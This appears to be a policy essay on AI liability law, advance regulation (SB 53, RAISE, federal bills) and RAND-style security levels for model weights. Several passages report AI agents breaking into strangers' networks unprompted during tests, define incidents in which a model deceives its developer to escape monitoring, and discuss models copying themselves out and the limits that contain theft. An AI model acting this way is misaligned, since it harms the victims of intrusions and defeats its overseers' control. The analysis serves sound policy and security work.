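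- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Only frontier developers would be liable. A model would count as frontier if it is general-purpose, is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Deployers, universities and end users would be exempt. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the full damages, and they could divide the bill among themselves afterwards. A victim could therefore collect the full amount from any of these developers that can pay.

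Under the act, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model "acted on its own". The act would void any contract clause that makes others reimburse a frontier developer, so developers could not shift their liability to smaller firms. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. The act would ban forced arbitration and give victims six years from discovering the injury to file a claim. It would also leave negligence and other existing claims in place.

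For five years, a company that releases a model's weights would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those that modified versions cause. This is a heavy burden, because the developer no longer controls the model. The rule would mostly affect developers that American courts can reach, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

The bill could also cover the harm that stolen weights do to others, which trade-secret law leaves out. It makes the developer liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by its model", which, read literally, includes harm from a stolen copy. But the harm from a single break-in like Harrow's would fall far below the thresholds. The twelve-month rule might let victims add up many smaller attacks if a court accepted copying data as property damage or the targets as critical infrastructure.

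### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has already passed a new product liability directive that does not require victims to prove carelessness. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which addresses much of the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence.

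The directive does not cover business losses, as InternetUA notes. It therefore leaves out the costs of investigation and repair and the lost trade, which make up most of what companies lose in a break-in. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of private data. A person whose family photographs an agent erased could sue, but purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not qualify. If Harrow were in Europe, neither the firm nor the patients whose records the agent copied could recover anything under the directive, though the patients might have a claim under data protection law.

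### What business executives want

Executives at Reuters NEXT, a conference in New York in early December, were concerned about those losses. Hackers using AI had recently broken into the websites of more than 100 companies within weeks, according to *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), an account of the event by the Chinese financial site 中财网. InternetUA puts the attacker's cost at a few tens of dollars for each successful break-in.

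The chief executive of Kraft Heinz, the food company, said that self-regulation was not enough and that the creators of AI models should bear more responsibility, but he was unsure who should ultimately pay for attacks. The head of UPS, the delivery company, placed more of the duty on businesses like her own. She said UPS must answer for the 70 petabytes of data it holds, though she also wanted AI companies to share responsibility for security costs. Harrow had waited nine days to fix a flaw, and the UPS chief said that seven days, once acceptable, is now too long.

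Her remark points to a weakness in any rule that makes the developer pay for everything. If Harrow expected full compensation, it would have less reason to install its updates. Legislators can reduce this problem by cutting the award when the victim was also careless, as American negligence law usually does.

Google's representative compared AI developers with computer makers, who are not liable for crimes people commit with their machines. The comparison is reasonable for an open-weight model that a criminal has downloaded. It is weaker for a model that a developer runs as an online service, because the developer can monitor a customer's account and close it. It does not fit cases where a model breaks into a system without being told to, because there is no criminal customer to blame.

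### Harms larger than a company's assets

Economists have long recognised that liability works poorly when the defendant cannot pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment under strict liability is

p × min(L, A)

where p is the probability of the harm, L is its size and A is the company's assets. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion), but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion (0.01 × $50 billion). It ignores 95% of the danger.

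Now suppose a $400 million precaution would halve the risk. It would spare the public $5 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $250 million, so the company would not buy it. Negligence law could give the company a reason to buy it, because a company that skipped the precaution would expect to pay $500 million and one that bought it would owe nothing. Buying it would therefore save $100 million. This works only if the court can identify the right precaution. The advantage also disappears under a law like the Future of Life Institute's, which keeps negligence claims but also makes careful companies pay.

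The objection is very serious for catastrophes, the only harms the institute's bill covers, but much less serious for the cyberattacks seen so far. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack that many consider the costliest on record, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. The company in the example could pay five times that amount. Smaller developers could not pay for damage on that scale, and a strict rule might encourage large ones to put risky work into subsidiaries with few assets.

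One response is to make insurance compulsory. An insurer that covered the whole trillion dollars would charge at least $10 billion, and the company could save $5 billion on its premium by halving the risk. But no insurer could pay out that much, and the Future of Life Institute itself describes harms "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". If the law required $200 billion of cover, the expected payout would rise to $2 billion, which is four times what the company would expect to pay without insurance but still a fifth of the expected harm.

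The American nuclear industry has a system of this kind. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount. A similar fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another's safety, but it would also require deciding who pays for damage above the cap. Insurers would need a way to price the risk, and they are still working out how their existing policies apply to AI incidents.

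Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) for near misses, smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes. The company would owe these damages while it still had money to pay them. In the example, the company ignores $9.5 billion of expected harm. If the same carelessness had a 50% chance of first causing a smaller incident, a court would have to add $19 billion ($9.5 billion ÷ 0.5) to the damages for that incident to make up the difference.

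American courts probably wouldn't allow that. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If the smaller incident had cost $100 million, an extra $19 billion would be 190 times the loss. Judges would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened.

Murphy's proposal to imprison executives avoids part of the problem, because the threat does not depend on the company's assets. An executive who expects bankruptcy to limit the company's losses may still fear a criminal trial. Prosecutors could also act after a small incident, without waiting for a catastrophe. But they would have to show what the executive knew or should have known, which is hard in a large company where many people share a decision.

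A company facing a $19 billion penalty or the prosecution of its executives would have strong reasons not to disclose incidents or near misses. AI companies themselves disclosed many of this year's incidents, and some victims might never have learned of them otherwise. These penalties would therefore work only alongside a duty to report incidents and some means for outsiders to check the records.

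## The case for duties on developers before harm occurs

A company that fears lawsuits may hide incidents or avoid looking for them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School bases a case for advance regulation on this problem. Tort law lets victims sue those who harmed them, and it includes both negligence and strict liability. Most of the article defends negligence as the best liability rule for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan would make it easier to use by letting a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person. But he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

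### Why a developer might not look

Ramakrishnan reasons as follows:

1. Some of the worst risks of frontier AI, such as systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood. Learning more about them is plausibly the most urgent task in governing the technology.
2. Frontier developers employ most of the leading experts and hold the newest technology, so society has to rely on them to do this work.
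3. A developer that must compensate victims has a reason not to investigate the harm it may have caused, and not to tell anyone what it finds.
4. Liability also gives too little reason for care when a harm would bankrupt the developer. One that already expects bankruptcy may even take bigger risks, because a success could save it and another disaster would cost it little more.
5. Changes to liability law probably cannot remove these incentives. The law therefore has to make developers investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent people the power to check that they do, before anyone suffers harm.

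Liability discourages companies from investigating harm most when victims are unlikely to trace it themselves. Suppose an AI company suspects that its agents broke into strangers' systems last month and did $20 million of damage, for which it would be liable. If it doesn't read its logs, the victims have a one-in-ten chance of tracing the break-ins to it, so it expects to pay $2 million. If it reads the logs and tells the victims, it expects to pay the full $20 million. Investigating and disclosing therefore adds $18 million to its expected costs, and a law that doubled the damages would double that amount.

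Strict liability and negligence both have this effect, and Ramakrishnan finds each worse in one respect. Every harm a company uncovers costs it money under strict liability, while under negligence its own test results can help prove that it knew of a danger and did too little.

He considers several fixes. Legislators could impose extra damages on a company that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had never employed independent evaluators. In the example, staying silent would cost the company more, on average, than disclosing only if the extra damages exceeded $180 million, or nine times the harm, because 0.1 × ($20 million + $180 million) = $20 million. If the victims had only a one-in-twenty chance of tracing the break-ins, the extra damages would have to exceed $380 million, or 19 times the harm. These sums support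 Ramakrishnan's doubt that better liability rules can solve the problem, since the incidents that are hardest to trace require the largest penalties relative to the harm.

### How far the argument goes

Events this year only partly support his view. Several AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own agents, although disclosure exposed them to lawsuits. They also had reputations to protect, and a victim might have spoken first. But nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they chose not to look for. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

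Negligence law also holds developers liable for some kinds of ignorance, such as missing a danger because they skipped a test that any reasonable developer would have run. It helps less with dangers that nobody has yet described, which worry Ramakrishnan most.

Regulation can also discourage developers from looking for problems. If a bad test result lets an official block a product worth billions of dollars, the developer has a reason to design a weak test. If the law requires a company to report incidents soon after discovering them, the company can avoid reporting by not looking for them. So the argument supports the kind of regulation Ramakrishnan asks for, in which the law requires an investigation and someone other than the developer runs or checks it.

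To argue that officials should approve every release, supporters have to rely on his point about harms too large for a company to pay for, because his point about investigation does not show this. No AI-enabled break-in so far has come close to causing that much harm. Supporters can reply that if legislators waited for one that did, the law would come too late.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already imposes such duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

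These duties began in August 2025. The act allowed the Commission to start fining developers who neglect them in August 2026, and it gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer runs the tests and does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. But the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A voluntary code of practice lists hacking among the risks that signatories must assess, and requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, whether or not anybody was hurt.

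American states have gone less far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares their bills with the European act and covers developments up to June 2026. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

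- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights.
- When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

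All developers above the training threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The company chooses its own tests, and the law lets no official block a release, but it does make the company's promises binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue in the tens of billions could pay easily. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The September accord at the White House had no such enforcer.

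A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, defends this light approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 should give them better evidence for the next law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

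The revenue threshold addresses a common complaint that small firms cannot afford advance regulation. If a law required a yearly audit costing $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on the audit, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it would hurt their smaller rivals more. Exempting smaller firms avoids this but leaves their models unchecked. The California legislature acknowledged this gap when it wrote that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law.

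### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will write the detailed rules and enforce them.

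New York's deadline is stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company therefore cannot delay its report by putting off a formal conclusion. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Large developers must also pay for oversight.

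But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature dropped a requirement for outside audits. If Ramakrishnan is right that developers have reasons not to look, that requirement was the most valuable part of the bill. Both states slightly reduce the fear of disclosure by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, so a victim's lawyer cannot simply ask the state for them.

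### What the state laws miss about hacking

California's legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its reasons for SB 53, yet the law would catch few of the incidents seen so far. California and New York share the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results
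- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the best American model, and the developer would not have to tell either state unless somebody got hurt. The thief might have the stolen copy for months before anyone could connect an injury to it.

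The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody either, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes. Catastrophic risk means the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. This definition covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a criminal closely directed an agent would fall outside it, however much damage the attack did, unless the model also escaped its user's control. The theft of Harrow Billing's 300,000 patient records would fall far short of all these tests.

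Legislators could fix much of this by changing a few words. SB 53's whistleblower protections already use a broader definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it leads to property loss.

### From transparency to federal approval

In September, US senators from both parties considered a stronger law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The secretary could then have enforced something like negligence law's duty of care before anyone was harmed. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

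On the same day, one senator's objection blocked a bill on AI safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, which saves weeks of debate but lets any senator block it. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have supported it.

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a draft bill in June that drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July it became the FRONTIER Act, with duties that increase with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and risk assessments among them. On 19 November Representatives Sara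 Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline of a SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed in early December, and on 3 December Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills. Anthropic also circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes that draft in detail. The proposals differ most over who examines a model and who can stop it.

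| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | The secretary, at a hearing after the order if the developer asks for one |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | The model must meet safety standards set by the government |
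| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The developer, which needs approval before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The department, before the court acts |

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would meet Ramakrishnan's demands most fully. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. The earlier test matters for uninstructed intrusions, because the best-known ones this summer took place during the companies' own security tests, so a check at release would have come too late. The evaluators would also need secure test environments, or their tests could lead to more break-ins of the same kind.

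The draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so its sponsors treat lawsuits and duties before harm occurs as complementary. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), meaning states could adopt stronger rules. Maloy, who needs to persuade other Republicans, stressed clear rules for companies and "an outside set of eyes" on their work.

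Most of the duties would not begin until 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. This delay strengthens Representative Burlison's worry about rules that arrive after the technology has changed. Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three, but they also call the delay its biggest problem.

The sponsors can partly answer this. The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, and the government could update its safety standards later without returning to Congress. Some of the delay is also hard to avoid, because the government has to compete with AI companies to hire evaluators. But unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs before its timetable can begin.

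### Can outside evaluators stay independent?

Schiff supports independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea he credits partly to the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that Congress has to act because otherwise only willing companies will accept monitors. The White House has begun to press for something similar without legislation. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

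Critics of regulation often warn of capture, in which an industry comes to control the people who are supposed to check it. Ramakrishnan gives reasons to expect capture among AI evaluators. Former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading evaluation groups, and some probably still own shares in their former employers. The groups also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the models.

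A legal right of access would remove the last of these problems, which is an argument for compulsory evaluation. But it would not stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence or meet any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

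The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a modest safeguard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether the new evaluation industry was still independent of the companies it served, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026). Using government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid the market for lenient audits altogether, but those testers could still favor the companies they tested if they hoped for jobs there.

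### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft bill would make it difficult to stop a release. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the department would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk.

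The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider how allowing the model might harm the public. A judge might consider this anyway, but the wording favours the company.

The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder for courts to restrict frontier models. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, argues that a law that removes state protections should at least create a federal system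 that can change over time.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim is critical of the draft overall but considers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

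Anthropic's preference for a judge is also understandable, given the export-control order it faced in June. The Institute for Law & AI has criticised such improvised action without due process and sees it as a reason for Congress to legislate. The July FRONTIER Act offers a compromise in which the commerce secretary could act first but would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, after which the developer could go to court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, adds that no federal official could restrict a frontier model in any other way on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

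### How much proof should the government need?

Learned Hand's cost-benefit test can also show when blocking a model is worthwhile. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and keeping the model off the market would cost $5 billion, the government should block any model with more than a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe.

If the evidence points to a 20% chance of a catastrophe, blocking the model prevents $20 billion of expected harm at a cost of $5 billion. But a judge who asked whether a catastrophe was more likely than not would allow the release. A licensing law can err in the other direction. If the developer had to show that the chance was below 1%, the regulator would block a model with a 2% chance, giving up $5 billion to avoid $2 billion of expected harm.

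The July FRONTIER Act keeps a model off the market while the company and the government argue, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the company keep selling it until the court rules. Anthropic's approach is safer for the company but more dangerous for everyone else if the government turns out to be right.

Ordinary hacking would probably not meet either test. A model that helped criminals break into thousands of firms like Harrow, one at a time, could do enormous damage without posing an imminent catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar complaint about the July bill. The bill would require reports within 72 hours on several kinds of incident, even if they cause no harm, but would let the government act only on large incidents. Trahan's revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would include them, so it could require better safeguards against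 everyday criminal use before a model reached the public.

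## The case for security standards at AI companies

Testing a model before release does little good if a thief later copies its weights and removes the safeguards. A security standard would require any company that holds a powerful model to protect it to a set level, even if the model is never released. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei asked for such a law, covering companies like his own. He wants strong protection for weights, regular simulated attacks on companies' defences, and cooperation with the government against "major threat actors".

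Thieves would want a model's weights in particular because copying them avoids the expense of training, which is almost all of the total, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Trade-secret law compensates only the developer, not the people the thief then attacks, so supporters of a standard argue that developers have too little reason to spend money on protecting weights.

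### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 routes an attacker might use to reach a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover exploiting weaknesses specific to AI software, getting into protected networks by eavesdropping or other means, gaining physical entry, attacking through suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations.

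Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A company might encrypt its model weights and guard its data centre, but still have the weights stolen because an engineer left a spare copy on a less secure server.

The researchers also defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money each could devote to a single operation. Experts rated how feasible each route was for each class. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could use the route it blocks. Eight routes were probably feasible only for states, which is one reason the top two levels require measures that most companies never consider.

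| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
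| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while chips process them, four layers |
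| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

Insiders are an exception within SL3. They have much less money than a criminal syndicate, but they already have access.

By definition, a system at any of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5 one could plausibly claim that the system would stop most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5.

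### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from frontier developers, wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so that a company could later switch to SL5 within six months.

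Under the draft, a company would develop and train its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would sit in "enclaves" that run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. The buildings would meet the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets, including shielding against stray radio signals. Nobody could bring in a wireless device, and only people who had passed the strictest vetting could enter without an escort.

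Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of what SL5 needs does not exist yet. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, which chipmakers would need years to add. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on a model. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

The draft treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, and many of the defences against spies would also work against it. An air gap would also stop an agent under test from reaching a stranger's network, which agents from several companies did this summer. But most companies will not have an air gap for years, and RAND's 2024 security levels cover only the theft of weights. A legislature that wanted to stop agents from breaking into networks without being told to would have to write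 separate rules for test environments.

### Limiting how much data can leave

Frontier models are enormous, and a defender can take advantage of their size. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method the thief used. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes this point about limits on outgoing data. With a limit in place, the time needed to steal a model over the network is at least

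t = 8S ÷ R

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, R is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, it would take 80,000 seconds to leave, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The company would then have three months to notice the theft instead of less than a day. The limit also works when every other defence has failed, because hardware enforces it and a thief who controls the company's software cannot raise it. But it has to cover all copies of the model together. If ten sites each held the weights behind a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days.

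The drawback is that answers to customers use the same connection. An English word takes up roughly 48 bits, so 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words a second. If each answer appears at 40 words a second, the connection can serve about 500 people at once, too few for a product with millions of users. At 100 megabits per second it could serve about 50,000, but a thief would need only a day to steal the model.

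Compression improves this trade-off because text usually compresses much more than weights do. If answers shrank to a tenth of their size, the slower line could serve 5,000 people without helping the thief much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a layered design, in which the most capable model answers only tightly limited questions from a weaker one. The weaker model writes the full reply to the customer, so very little data has to leave the part of the system that holds the valuable weights.

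A strict limit also makes it harder to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange huge amounts of data. The SL5 draft would make companies carry any data above the limit on encrypted drives, and it says this may make such training infeasible.

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Practice has since moved towards the first view. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), though how strongly this supports that view depends on how tight the limit is. Even a tight limit would not prevent distillation.

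### Why insights are harder to protect

A description of a new training method might take up one kilobyte, which a connection of 1 megabit per second would transmit in eight thousandths of a second. A researcher could also explain it in conversation. In July, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to protecting such insights, with the help of 20 experts.

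Stolen weights work immediately but provide only one model. A stolen insight into training methods can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who stole several years of these improvements could make up for a considerable shortage of chips.

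A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need the insights to work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack, six of which are new. These include drawing information out of employees in conversation, exploiting former employees and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44, because they depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

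The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no single person can give away all of it. At the second of the five insight levels, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments, monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. The fourth also covers employees' private lives, with strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. The fifth forbids remote work on protected insights, requires something like a government clearance and may involve living quarters on site.

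A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. It might protect the weights at level four and the insights at level two if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. A law limited to weights could therefore require a high level of security without controlling where researchers travel or whom they meet.

### What developers say they achieve

Anthropic describes its protections on its own scale, whose third level, ASL-3, is not the same as SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. The aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), quotes the list of attackers this covers, which includes criminal groups,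 corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

Anthropic had planned many measures to meet that aim. For example, staff would need a colleague's approval for temporary access to weights, and fake weights would act as bait to reveal intruders. But in the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as senior as a member of the research leadership, so ASL-3 is weaker in this respect. The outside review also criticised Anthropic for being vague about how much containment it needed and setting no threshold that anyone could check.

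Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version required specific security measures at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for any developer whose models dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally, because a careful developer that stopped to improve its security might fall behind careless ones.

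On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on the progress it expected from future models. Under its own recommendation, frontier developers should therefore already have security close to SL4, but its policy does not require even Anthropic to have it. This is a good argument for a law. If a company thinks a level of protection is necessary but fears falling behind its competitors by adopting it first, a law that also binds them would remove much of the problem.

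Anthropic's public goals show how far away the highest security levels are. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype for doing its main work under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose, but had given little attention to the accompanying physical protection. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and to finish a broad programme of improvements by July 2027.

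Other developers describe their security differently. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set its own standard instead. These documents set out the security a company intends or recommends, which may differ from what a skilled attacker would find.

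Frontier developers do not publish their security levels, and outside estimates are scarce. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) guessed that most were just completing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and based this on dealings with the companies. The estimate is now 18 months old, and both the defences and the attackers have changed since.

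### Which security duties are binding

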